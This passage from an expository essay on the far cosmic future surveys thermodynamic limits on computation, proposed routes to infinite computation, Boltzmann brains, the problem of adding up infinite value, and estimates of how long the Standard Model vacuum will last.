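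Noyes and Lindesay suggest that a clever society might get energy from the horizon's radiation by using it to heat a boiler above the horizon's temperature. But focusing thermal radiation can't make anything hotter than its source, and no engine can run once everything is at the same temperature. Krauss and Starkman had already noted that cooling a body takes more energy than can be recovered as the radiation warms it again.

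With other kinds of dark energy, the horizon's temperature has no minimum. Freese and Kinney show that if w is constant and above −1, the expansion rate and the horizon's temperature both fall as 1/t. That is faster than Dyson's strategy needs, since p is at most 1/2. They also studied quintessence, a field that rolls slowly down an energy curve. If the curve is V ∝ φ^n with n negative, the horizon's temperature falls as t^(−q), where q = |n|/(4 + |n|). Dyson's strategy needs p to be above 1/3, so q must also exceed 1/3, which requires n to be below −2.

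Freese and Kinney also reply to the argument about energy levels. As the horizon grows, longer wavelengths fit inside it, so lower-energy states keep becoming available. They call their own reasoning speculative and question whether such a system still counts as finite. Their calculation also assumes that hibernation is reliable, so it shows that the background temperature need not stop endless thought, but not that endless thought is possible. As long as expansion accelerates, material that could provide more memory keeps disappearing beyond the horizon, so memory stays finite.

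Krauss and Starkman may have left out an energy source. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, consider universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions. Light travelling in different directions then cools at different rates, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. In an open universe, even an arbitrarily small difference in expansion can last forever and power an infinite amount of processing. This holds even if the engine's efficiency falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. The calculation gives an upper estimate of what thermodynamics permits and doesn't include a design for a machine. A positive cosmological constant, or any other lasting acceleration, would smooth out the differences too quickly for this to work.

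In the ambiguous case from the previous section, dark energy fades but doesn't vanish. Suppose it falls to a millionth of its present density and then stays constant. The minimum temperature is proportional to the square root of the density, so it would be a thousandth of what it would be if the density never fell. Each operation would take much less energy, but the total number of operations would still be finite.

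### Erasing, reversing and correcting

How much computing a finite energy supply allows depends on which operations use it up. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses up at least kT ln 2 of energy, because erasure merges two possible states into one and the lost entropy must appear elsewhere as heat. This minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature and 2.6 × 10^(−53) joules at the de Sitter temperature.

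In 2004, Dyson's critics Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit on computation in a universe with a cosmological constant. *Universal Limits on Computation* describes a shell of self-copying machines that spreads out at nearly the speed of light, turns matter into radiation and beams it home. Radiation from more than halfway to the horizon never gets back, and the rest loses energy as space expands. They estimate the energy collected at about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by the energy needed to erase one bit at the de Sitter temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. If the machines compute where they are and send home only the results, the total is about a sixth of that, because each machine soon loses contact. Since 1.35 × 10^120 is only about 400 doublings of one, Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 months or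 so, can't continue for more than 600 years.

However, not every operation erases information. A *reversible* computation keeps enough information to run backwards. A computer can store all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then retrace its steps until the memory is blank again. In principle, only setting the input and writing the output require energy. The limit of 10^120 bits therefore doesn't restrict the number of reversible steps.

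Errors do restrict computation. A computer can move a wrong bit into spare memory without erasing it, but the spare memory eventually fills up and must be reset. Cooling suppresses errors caused by heat, but not those caused by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. According to Sandberg and colleagues, tunnelling becomes the limiting source of errors below about 10^(−8) kelvin. They expect large, heavy memories to have extremely low error rates, but never zero, because even solid matter flows like a liquid over 10^65 years.

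Even a low error rate defeats Dyson's strategy if it stays constant. If each correction uses energy in proportion to T, and T falls as t^(−p), then the total energy used for corrections is proportional to ∫ t^(−p) dt, which is infinite for any p up to 1. Dyson's strategy requires p to be at most 1/2. Endless thought on finite energy would therefore require the error rate to fall towards zero.

A computer can't escape by finishing each step before errors build up, because haste also has a price. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that driving a reversible computer forward causes a kind of friction. The entropy it creates per step is inversely proportional to the time τ that the step takes. Errors at a constant rate add a cost proportional to τ. The total cost per step is then

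A/τ + Bτ,

where A and B measure friction and errors. It is lowest at τ = √(A/B), where it equals 2√(AB). Unless A or B can fall to zero, every step has a minimum entropy cost, and a finite capacity to absorb entropy pays for finitely many steps.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy as the universe cools, so a civilisation might be able to compute more by saving its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that nobody has seen aliens because the oldest civilisations may be *aestivating*, or sleeping through a hot season. A joule used when the background has cooled to the de Sitter temperature can erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. The mass of the Earth would then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

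A working computer heats itself, so the real gain depends on how slowly it runs. For a civilisation that controls a supercluster of galaxies, Sandberg and colleagues estimate:

- 10^80 erasures, if it uses up its ordinary matter within 10^33 years, in case protons then decay;
- 10^93, if it runs at 10^(−8) kelvin for about 6 × 10^44 years;
- 10^115, if it stays near the de Sitter temperature and pauses for 10^17 years after each erasure.

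Bennett and colleagues accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion that a civilisation should wait. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the entropy from erasure must go into the cosmic background. Today there are many other places to put it, because hot stars, cold gas and planets are far from equilibrium with one another. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power erasures and move the entropy into the cold one. The number of bits erased depends only on how much more entropy the two bodies can hold, not on the background temperature. If the engine is reversible and the civilisation keeps control of both bodies, the civilisation loses nothing it could have used later.

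Waiting pays only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to one temperature. The difference between this matter and the cooling background is then the only resource left. For a store with constant heat capacity C at temperature T_R and a background at T, the number of possible erasures is

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

For small T this grows roughly as 1/T, so a civilisation that waits gains enormously. One that exploits every slight fall in the background temperature gains almost nothing after its first round, because each fall of ΔT allows a number of erasures proportional only to (ΔT)². Bennett and colleagues warn that their model assumes an infinitely large background, an assumption that may fail when few photons are left.

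Anders Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the aestivation argument fairly, and the thermodynamics of their reply is sound. The reply removes the reason to stay idle now, but a cold background would still bring a large gain. It also gives a civilisation a reason to take control of matter early, before stars and other natural processes use up the thermodynamic differences.

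### Routes to an infinite total

Some proposals would avoid these limits by fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time or by leaving this region of the universe. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that infinitely many steps could fit into the finite life of a collapsing universe. Temperature rises without limit before the final singularity, so thought can speed up without limit too. Dyson had already rejected this idea. In a uniform collapse dominated by matter, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), where τ is now the time left. For a creature at that temperature, the total number of thoughts is proportional to ∫ τ^(−2/3) dτ, which is finite, while the energy needed is proportional to ∫ τ^(−4/3) dτ, which is infinite. A creature hotter than the background could have infinitely many thoughts but would still need infinite energy. *Universe creation on a computer* reaches the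 same conclusion about energy.

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) describes a universe in which life has infinitely many experiences before it ends. He argues that the number of experiences is the best measure of time. This universe must be spatially closed, have no event horizons, and end in a single point. Light can then circle the universe infinitely many times before the end, so every part can stay in contact with every other. The universe collapses unevenly, and life steers the collapse to extract the energy it needs.

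Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, cites a result that closed universes ending in a single point have measure zero among possible starting conditions, so a randomly chosen one has zero probability of ending this way. Life would have to intervene infinitely many times to bring about such an ending. Tipler treats this as evidence that life will do so, because he thinks the laws of physics would otherwise contradict one another near the end. But a conflict between theories at extreme densities more naturally suggests that one of them fails there, and physicists have no accepted theory of gravity for such densities. Tipler's argument also requires space to be closed and the universe to recollapse, and the latest data do not favor a recollapse.

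The philosophers John Earman and John Norton examined a different possibility in general relativity. In some spacetimes, a computer can run for an infinite time by its own clock while an observer elsewhere receives all its signals within a finite time. The idealised interior of a rotating black hole is an example. The energy of the signals reaching the observer would rise without limit, and even slight disturbances probably destroy the part of the interior where the observer would receive them. The computer would also still have to run for ever, so the limits on energy, memory and errors would still apply to it.

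A civilisation might also try to outlast its universe by sending a message into a new one. In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues consider the possibility that a universe with a positive cosmological constant occasionally produces a bubble of inflation, the very rapid expansion that many cosmologists think preceded the hot Big Bang. Each bubble would grow into a region with infinitely many galaxies. A durable container carrying the message might drift until a bubble engulfs it. But black holes also form at random in such a universe, about e^(10^122) times as often as bubbles, so one would almost certainly swallow the container first.

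Making a new inflating region on purpose would require compressing a small region of high-energy vacuum until it collapses. It would look like a black hole from outside, and a quantum jump inside it might start inflation. At the energy scale of typical inflation models, the probability of this is about e to the power −10^14. The probability is higher at higher energies, but less information can be sent into the new region, because the container carrying it has to be smaller than the horizon there. At the typical scale, the container could hold about 10^13 bits, a hundredth of the text in the Library of Congress.

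Edward Farhi and Alan Guth proved that creating such a region without a quantum jump requires negative energy density somewhere. Negative energy does occur in quantum physics, for example between two metal plates placed very close together. For simple fields, however, theorems limit how much negative energy can exist and for how long, and these limits rule out the amount needed at ordinary inflation energies. Nobody knows how far these theorems extend to interacting fields. Another conjecture, which depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has, is that spacetime has a maximum curvature. If it does, the inside of every black hole would become a new inflating universe without anyone having to create it.

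Physics hasn't ruled out these routes, but none has been shown to lead to an infinite total. They might still dominate the choices of an agent that multiplies even a tiny probability by an infinite payoff.

| Future | Background temperature | Endless operations for one civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | falls to about 3 × 10^(−30) kelvin | no |
| Constant w between −1 and −1/3 | falls towards zero | yes for Freese and Kinney, with finite memory; no for Krauss and Starkman |
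| Dark energy fades away | falls towards zero | yes for Dyson if life is analog; no for Krauss and Starkman |
| Same, in an open universe with uneven expansion | falls towards zero | yes for Barrow and Hervik |
| Recollapse | rises without limit | only with infinite energy, as Tipler proposes |

### Operations and value

Suppose that all value comes from computation, including the computation in brains, and that no operation adds or subtracts more than a fixed amount v. If there are N operations in total, their total value lies between −Nv and Nv, and the order of addition doesn't affect it. Under a cosmological constant, a goal that covers only what civilisations compute in the affectable region therefore has a finite total, provided that errors can't vanish and the exotic routes fail. That total could be enormous. If one second of human experience requires 10^23 erasures, as Dyson's estimate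 implies, then 10^120 erasures are enough for about 10^97 seconds, or more than 10^87 human lifetimes.

A finite total is well defined, but choices based on it may change with the estimate used. Estimates for a single supercluster range from 10^80 to 10^115 erasures, depending on how long matter lasts and how cold a computer can run. This uncertainty doesn't affect a choice between two ways of using the same far future if it multiplies the value of both by the same factor. But it can reverse a choice between a benefit now and a slightly better chance of reaching that future.

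If the number of operations is infinite, the difficulties with infinite sums return. For an agent that values equal experiences equally whenever they occur, endless good thoughts have infinite total value, and the total for an endless mixture of good and bad thoughts may depend on the order in which they are added.

Infinitely many operations need not produce infinitely many different experiences. A memory of M bits has only 2^M possible states, so a computer that runs forever with a finite memory must return to some of them infinitely often. Freese and Kinney's immortals would be in this position. Krauss and Starkman don't count the eternal reshuffling of the same data as life. Physics can't determine whether a repeated experience has value again, because that depends on what the value locations are. If they are moments in time, every repetition counts and the total can be infinite, whereas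 if they are distinct experiences, each counts once and the total is finite. The choice matters even under a cosmological constant. The limit of 10^120 bits applies to computation powered by free energy, but random fluctuations in de Sitter space may keep producing the same states after that energy is gone.

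## Random fluctuations in an empty, accelerating universe

Under a cosmological constant, only the horizon's faint radiation remains after the Local Group's stars have burned out and its black holes have evaporated. Many physicists think that random fluctuations in this radiation would occasionally produce larger things, including observers. If this de Sitter space lasts for ever, a goal that covers the entire future has to include those observers too.

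### Finitely many states

The entropy limit of about 3 × 10^122 mentioned earlier comes from the area of the horizon. In units of Boltzmann's constant, it is

S = A/4 = 3π/Λ,

where A is the horizon's area and Λ is the cosmological constant. Both are in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity, in which a length of 1 is about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres.

In statistical mechanics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states that look alike from outside. Around 2000, the physicists Tom Banks and Willy Fischler proposed that the region inside the horizon has only about e^S independent quantum states in total. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026), which Banks and Fischler coauthored, still defends the proposal. It remains a conjecture, since ordinary quantum field theory gives the same region infinitely many states. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* finds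 that a finite entropy also conflicts with the symmetry of ideal de Sitter space. One explanation it offers is that eternal de Sitter space doesn't exist, because some instability always destroys it first.

In 2002, Lisa Dyson, Kleban and Susskind worked out in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* what would follow if the region were a closed system with standard quantum behaviour. They compared it to a sealed box whose gas starts in one corner. The gas spreads out and seems to stay that way, but after a time of about e^S it gathers in the corner again.

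The quantum version of this recurrence theorem requires separate energy levels. Any state of the system is then a combination of parts, one for each level, and each part acts like a clock hand turning at its own constant speed. Finitely many of these parts make up nearly all of the state, so the rest can be ignored. Whatever the speeds of the remaining hands, they all return close to their starting positions at the same time, infinitely often, and each time the whole system is almost back in its original state.

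Less complete returns to order typically happen sooner. A fluctuation with entropy S′ takes up a share e^(S′−S) of all the states. *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology* (2009) assumes that the system spends the same share of its time there, so the typical wait is about e^(S−S′).

Such a fluctuation might have started our own universe. Dyson and colleagues put the entropy at the start of inflation at about 10^10, so the wait for another start would be about e^(10^120) on their rounded value of S. But they found that fluctuations would produce worlds like ours far more often in other ways. About e^(10^100) microscopic states look like the present universe, and only e^(10^10) of them could have developed from inflation. Nearly all the others arose from equilibrium through a long series of coincidences. Worlds with the same chemical elements but a microwave background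 at 10 kelvin instead of 2.7 would be even more common than worlds like ours. Their light atomic nuclei would have survived only by luck, because the hotter early universe should have destroyed them.

An orderly history like ours would therefore be an extreme exception. Dyson and colleagues suggested that the universe may have no true cosmological constant, though they accepted that one of their other assumptions might be wrong. If dark energy is weakening, that would remove the problem only if no positive constant remained. If its density levelled off at a millionth of the present value, S would rise to about 10^128, and recurrences would take longer but still happen.

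### Boltzmann brains

In the 1890s, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the visible world might be a chance fluctuation in a universe that is otherwise in equilibrium. Arthur Eddington found the flaw in 1931. Large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones, so if such a universe contains mathematical physicists, it should contain hardly any order beyond what they need to exist. In the extreme case, the fluctuation is a *Boltzmann brain*, a single brain with false memories, surrounded by empty space.

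In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll estimates how often random fluctuations produce a working brain. He assumes that such a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter. Producing a gram of matter takes the energy of about 10^66 particles of radiation at the de Sitter temperature. The entropy falls by about the same number, so brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10^66).

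Carroll then compares two imaginary universes, each as large as the part of ours we can observe. The first ends at about our universe's present age, and the second lasts for a time of e^(10^122). Each has between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers, who evolved after a Big Bang. The expected number of Boltzmann brains in the first is 10^96 × e^(−10^66), which is practically zero. In the second it is e^(10^122) × e^(−10^66), which is still about e^(10^122) because subtracting 10^66 from 10^122 makes almost no difference. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) explains that if the second universe never ended, it would have infinitely many Boltzmann brains and comparatively few normal observers.

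The exact quantum state takes far longer to recur than either kind of fluctuation takes to occur. *Gravity can significantly modify classical and quantum Poincare recurrence theorems* (2016) gives the recurrence time as a double exponential of the entropy.

| Event | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A Boltzmann brain appears | e^(10^66) | Carroll |
| A state like the start of inflation appears | e^(10^120) | Dyson and colleagues |
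| The full quantum state nearly repeats | e to the power e^(10^122) | *Gravity can significantly modify classical and quantum Poincare recurrence theorems* |

The table needs no unit of time because the choice of unit barely changes the exponents. Switching from the shortest meaningful time to the present age of the universe divides each number by about 10^61, which lowers an exponent such as 10^66 by only 140.

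For the same reason, a civilisation's achievements hardly delay when the fluctuations outweigh them. Under a cosmological constant, the limits on computation allowed about 10^97 seconds of human experience. If each Boltzmann brain lasts one second, matching that total takes about 10^97 times as long as the first brain takes to appear. That factor is only about e^223, so the wait is still about e^(10^66).

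Counting up to a cutoff date doesn't help. Page (2014) points out in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* that as the date moves later, the count comes mostly from times near the cutoff, when only fluctuations produce observers. He proposed counting observers per unit of volume and weighting each moment by 1/(1 + t²), with t in Planck units. All the time after t then has a combined weight of only about 1/t, so even if brains keep forming forever, the late ones contribute almost nothing. Page designed this weighting to predict what observers see. An agent that used it to add up value would give later lives less weight, which impartiality forbids.

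### Whether anyone could believe such a theory

A simple argument against a theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains is that a typical observer would be one, and we are not. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object to assuming that we are typical of all observers. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter has a trillion intelligent inhabitants. If it does, most observers in the solar system live there. So if we assumed we were typical, we could conclude from being human that the inhabitants almost certainly don't exist, without looking.

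Carroll accepts that we should compare ourselves only with observers who have exactly our memories and surroundings. But in an endless fluctuating universe, chance produces observers with our memories, our telescopes and apparent microwave background radiation, and they vastly outnumber those with a real past. Checking again a second later doesn't help, because chance also produces observers who seem to remember having checked.

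If we are such observers, our memories and our knowledge of physics have no connection with the past. That includes the measurements of supernovae and galaxies that led us to believe in a cosmological constant. Carroll calls the theory *cognitively unstable* because, if it were true, we would have no good reason to believe it. He recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

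Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, replies that ordinary probability theory is enough to reject theories in which most observations belong to Boltzmann brains. In his approach, each theory divides a total probability of one among all the observations it predicts. If most of those observations are the disordered experiences of Boltzmann brains, orderly observations like ours have a tiny probability. This reply depends on comparing ourselves with all observers, so anyone who accepts Hartle and Srednicki's objection will reject it.

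Philosophers and physicists still disagree about this argument. *Realism about the external world* (2026) restates it and notes its use in ruling out cosmological models. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the number of Boltzmann brains in a model is no reason to reject it for someone who starts with a suitable preference for simpler hypotheses, because they would make ordinary inferences even if they knew the universe was full of Boltzmann brains. Without any preference among hypotheses, it argues, they would have to conclude that they were probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that had none.

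This reply may rescue science, but it doesn't help an agent with a goal over the whole future. Even if the agent is sure that it isn't a Boltzmann brain, it may still have to count the experiences of Boltzmann brains. Carroll's argument helps only if the agent gives the theory a probability of exactly zero, because even a very small chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite.

### Whether anything happens in the vacuum

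The fluctuations might never occur. *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, 2014) argues that nothing changes over time in de Sitter space once it has reached its vacuum state. A quantum system with a definite energy doesn't change in any observable way, and neither does a thermal mixture of such systems. The de Sitter vacuum looks like such a mixture to anyone inside the horizon. It therefore differs from a box of gas at constant temperature, where the molecules still move and can gather by chance.

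A particle detector in an empty, accelerating universe would still register random hits. But a detector must start in an orderly state to record anything, and the vacuum contains no such device. On this view, vacuum fluctuations are the spread of results that measurements would give if someone made them.

The universe isn't in its vacuum state yet, but disturbances keep leaving through the horizon. For heavy particles, the remaining disturbance shrinks by a factor of e about every 11.5 billion years, given Ord's figure for the expansion rate. Boddy and colleagues therefore expect only a small, finite number of Boltzmann brains before everything becomes still.

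Their argument requires infinitely many quantum states, so that disturbances can leave and never return. If the number of states is finite, as Banks and Fischler propose, the horizon absorbs the disturbances and eventually sends them back, and brains keep appearing. There may be an exception if empty space can also exist in a form with zero energy, because the full theory then has infinitely many states and our region could become still before it decayed into that form.

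The argument also assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state never collapses. If states sometimes collapse at random, true fluctuations would probably continue. Another objection is that events are real whenever they are part of a consistent quantum history, even if the overall state never changes. But by that standard, Boltzmann brains would also exist in empty space with no cosmological constant, so almost every cosmology would have them.

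Two papers from 2026 look for other ways to avoid Boltzmann brains or recurrences. *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* raises the possibility that empty de Sitter space has a temperature but no Boltzmann brains. It compares this to the quantum fluctuations of inflation, which become physical only when the universe changes state or a material detector is present. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* still assumes a finite number of states but describes a system that never recurs, because many of its properties keep changing at random. It also argues that heavier and more robust detectors leave fewer states of the universe accessible, which makes recurrences harder to observe. But a goal over the entire cosmic future depends on whether recurrences happen, not on how easy they are to observe.

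*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) accepts recurrence but disputes that small fluctuations must be the most common. In the exactly periodic universe it describes, one enormous fluctuation produces most of the intelligent observers. This would solve the Boltzmann brain problem, but the number of observers over all time would still be infinite.

### Almost every act causes almost everything

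If fluctuations continue forever at a steady rate, the total value of the future is infinite unless their average value is zero. It is also unclear whether the total would be positive or negative. Someone who values pleasure would count a moment of it in a Boltzmann brain, while someone who values knowledge or achievement might give the same brain no value. But fluctuations would also produce whole planets with real histories, and although these would be much rarer, there would be infinitely many of them too.

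The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes argue in *The Weirdness of the World* that an agent's choices affect which fluctuations occur. If they didn't, the agent could ignore the fluctuations. When you raise your hand, you deflect light and air molecules. Some of the light escapes into space and strikes a dust grain or a star, which then sends out other particles on slightly different paths, and these disturb further systems. Some of these chains may die out, but each disturbance can start many new ones, so Schwitzgebel and Barandes assume that at least one continues forever.

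They also assume that galaxies keep forming by chance after all the present stars are gone, and that the rate doesn't fall towards zero. A chain of disturbances then meets infinitely many inhabited galaxies. In one of them, a stray particle triggers an alert on a telescope, and a scientist stays to look at it and misses the hiking trip on which she would have died. In another, a particle leads to a scientist's death. If such a disturbance has some fixed chance of causing a given kind of event, raising your hand will cause infinitely many events of that kind. If you keep your hand still, the consequences are equally endless but involve different people.

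Accelerating expansion makes such endless chains less likely. It stretches light, so visible light leaving your hand today would have a wavelength as large as the horizon after about 1.3 trillion years. In quantum field theory, other disturbances leave the region within the horizon, and the region approaches the same vacuum whatever anyone did. If random collapses later produced observers there, the probabilities of those observers appearing wouldn't depend on what anyone does now.

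In Banks and Fischler's closed region, standard quantum evolution never makes two different states identical, so two acts that lead to different states now will lead to different states forever. The assumption that the region is closed makes Boltzmann brains hardest to avoid, and it also gives present acts endless effects that nobody could predict.

### Adding up endless consequences

Schwitzgebel (2023) asks in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* how an agent could compare giving money to charity with using it to burn down a neighbour's house if each act has infinitely many good and bad effects. Each total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If good outweighs bad in the long run, both totals are +∞, and the acts tie. Comparing averages also produces a tie, since a finite difference between the acts disappears when averaged over infinitely many effects.

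Suppose instead that good and bad balance on average. Each distant region contributes a random amount of about one unit, positive or negative, and the contributions under the two acts are independent. After n regions, these contributions typically make the two totals differ by about √(2n) units. After about 500 billion regions, this random difference is as large as an initial advantage of a million units. From then on, the act with the higher total keeps changing, so which act is better depends on where one stops counting. This goal therefore fails the test of arbitrary choices, even though each region's value is finite.

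Schwitzgebel also rejects assuming that the unknown effects of both acts are equal in expectation and subtracting them, because ordinary subtraction can fail for infinite series. This objection doesn't rule out the approach, since a rule could compare the expected effects region by region before adding anything up. But he is right that doubting the cosmology doesn't avoid the problem, because even a 0.01 per cent chance of an undefined total makes the whole expected value undefined. He concludes that agents should discount distant effects or limit which ones they consider, even though no known way of doing so is elegant.

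### Whether repetition adds value

Endless fluctuations would also repeat the same lives and experiences. Schwitzgebel imagines a universe that collapses and then goes through exactly the same history again. If one run has value x, two runs might be worth x, 2x, something in between, or less than x.

Schwitzgebel uses the example of a goldfish to argue that repetition adds value. The goldfish forgets everything after 30 seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes and enjoys the same reeds and stones each time as if they were new. Stopping it would deprive it of something good, however many times it had already gone round. Schwitzgebel allows that the first time may be special and that each repeat may add less, but he thinks the added value doesn't shrink towards zero. Endless repetition of a good history would then have infinite value.

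The goldfish is a single animal that wants to go on, and stopping it frustrates that wish. No one exists between one run of the universe and the next to have such a wish, and Schwitzgebel doubts that a future duplicate of you would be you. The example therefore shows that a repetitive life can be worth continuing, but it gives less support to the view that duplicates add value.

If repeated experiences add no value, a region with finitely many states has a finite total value even if fluctuations never stop, just as a computer with finite memory does. The same is true if each repeat is worth a fixed fraction r of the one before, since an experience first worth x then contributes x/(1 − r) in total. But if fluctuations eventually produce every possible experience infinitely often, they do so whatever anyone does now, so the total is finite and well defined but the same for every act.

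## Vacuum decay and the expected length of the future

Random fluctuations can continue forever only if empty space lasts forever, and particle physics suggests that it may not. The energy of empty space depends on the values of the fields that fill it, such as the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. A field can settle at a value where any small change would raise the energy but a much larger change would lower it. Physicists call this a *metastable* or false vacuum. The field is like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside, except that it can escape by quantum tunnelling through the barrier.

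### How a vacuum decays

In 1977 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Curtis Callan showed how to calculate the rate of decay. Tunnelling everywhere at once is practically impossible, so decay starts with a small bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. Let d be the energy that each unit of volume releases when it changes, and u the energy that each unit area of the bubble's wall costs. A bubble of radius R then has the energy

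E = 4πR²u − (4π/3)R³d.

The bubble's energy rises with its radius R until R = 2u/d and then falls, reaching zero at R = 3u/d. A bubble smaller than 2u/d shrinks again, because shrinking lowers its energy. Tunnelling conserves energy, so a lasting bubble appears at the radius 3u/d, where the interior releases as much energy as the wall requires. The bubble then expands, and its wall soon approaches the speed of light.

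The decay rate Γ is the number of bubbles that form per unit of volume and time. It has the form

Γ = P e^(−S),

where the exponent S matters far more than the factor P. According to the review in Bedroya, Montero and colleagues (2020), *de Sitter Bubbles and the Swampland*, S is proportional to u⁴/d³ when gravity is negligible. Doubling the energy of the wall therefore makes S 16 times as large.

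Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation in 1980. If the new vacuum has negative energy, the space inside the bubble collapses in a big crunch. If its energy is still positive, the inside keeps expanding and may decay again.

A place survives until time t only if no bubble has formed in its past light cone. The chance of this is e^(−ΓV₄), where Γ is the rate of bubble formation per unit volume per unit time and V₄ is the cone's spacetime volume. In a universe that doesn't expand, V₄ = (π/3)t⁴, in units where the speed of light is 1. The typical survival time is then about Γ^(−1/4), which particle physicists quote as the lifetime of the vacuum.

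### The Standard Model estimate

In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of all forces except gravity, the number λ measures how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes λ fall as energy rises. Baer and Barger (2026) explain in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* that λ becomes negative near 10^10 GeV, about ten billion times the energy in a proton's mass. A vastly stronger Higgs field would then have less energy than the present one, which makes our vacuum metastable.

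Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, calculated how long such a vacuum lasts. On their figures, λ reaches its lowest value, −0.0138, at about 3 × 10^17 GeV, which gives

S = 8π²/(3|λ|) ≈ 1,900.

The factor e^(−1900) is about 10^(−826). Other factors raise the decay rate somewhat, giving the vacuum a lifetime of 10^161 years. The chance that a bubble would already have reached us is about 10^(−606).

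Because the exponent is so large, small errors have a large effect on the rate. If |λ| were a tenth larger, the rate would be about 10^75 times higher. Andreassen and colleagues give a range of 10^102 to 10^321 years at 68 per cent confidence, and 10^65 to 10^1383 years at 95 per cent. Three measurements account for much of this uncertainty.

| Measurement, as of 2017 | Effect of its error on the decay rate |
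|---|---|
| Top quark mass, 173.1 ± 0.6 GeV | multiplies it by 10^(−364) to 10^198 |
| Strength of the strong force, 0.1181 ± 0.0011 | multiplies it by 10^(−240) to 10^156 |
| Higgs mass, 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV | multiplies it by 10^(−48) to 10^43 |

A heavier top quark speeds up decay, and a heavier Higgs particle slows it down. With the other measurements fixed, the vacuum would be absolutely stable if the top quark were lighter than 171.18 GeV, and would probably have decayed already if the quark were heavier than 177.68 GeV.

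In 2017 the measurements disfavoured absolute stability at about 2.5 standard deviations, but the evidence is now less clear. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) uses a top quark mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. Given the sensitivities in the table, this change alone would lengthen the lifetime to more than 10^250 years. Baer and Barger cite a slightly higher boundary for absolute stability, 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. An average based on how often collisions produce top quarks puts the mass at 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, within about one standard deviation of the boundary. Another analysis, which allows for the brief binding of top quarks to their antiparticles, gives 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, about 2.6 standard deviations above it. Experiments that reconstruct the quark from its decay products report errors of less than 0.4 GeV, but they measure a parameter of the simulation software. Converting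 that parameter into the mass used in the theory involves a shift and an uncertainty of 0.5 to 1 GeV.

All these figures assume that no unknown particles affect the Higgs field, even at energies far beyond any accelerator's reach. New physics at arbitrarily high energies could speed up decay, so Andreassen and colleagues see no sensible way to set a lower limit on the lifetime. New physics that appears at or below about 10^13 GeV could also stabilise the vacuum. *Higgs near-criticality at future colliders* (2025) discusses extra matter particles that, by themselves, would cut the expected lifetime to less than the universe's present age. *Saving or Destroying the Universe with Axion-Like Particles* (2025) uses the vacuum's survival so far to limit how strongly another hypothetical kind of particle can interact with known ones.

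### What our survival shows

Our survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems that vacuum decay is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can exist only where no such catastrophe has happened yet. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a region every 10,000 years on average, the few survivors would find no catastrophe in their past. Astronomers can't look for vacuum decay elsewhere, as they can for disasters that destroy distant planets or stars, because the bubble arrives together with the light that would reveal it.

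Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time until a catastrophe. They concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent.

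The same limit also constrains the risk from particle accelerators. Natural collisions between cosmic rays and matter should trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, so the risk from accelerators is at most about one in 10^12 per year.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that their reasoning contains a fundamental error and that the Earth's age gives no information about the rate of catastrophes. Their argument does require us to be typical of all observers, which Hartle and Srednicki refuse to assume. *Empirical constraints on vacuum decay in the stringy landscape* (2007) argues that if infinitely many regions like ours exist, some survive however fast the vacuum decays, so our existence sets no lower limit on its lifetime. That is right if the only evidence is that we exist, but Tegmark and Bostrom also used when the Earth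 formed. Even if their argument works, it allows a lifetime of a few billion years, so it can't confirm an estimate of 10^161 years.

### A constant hazard in de Sitter space

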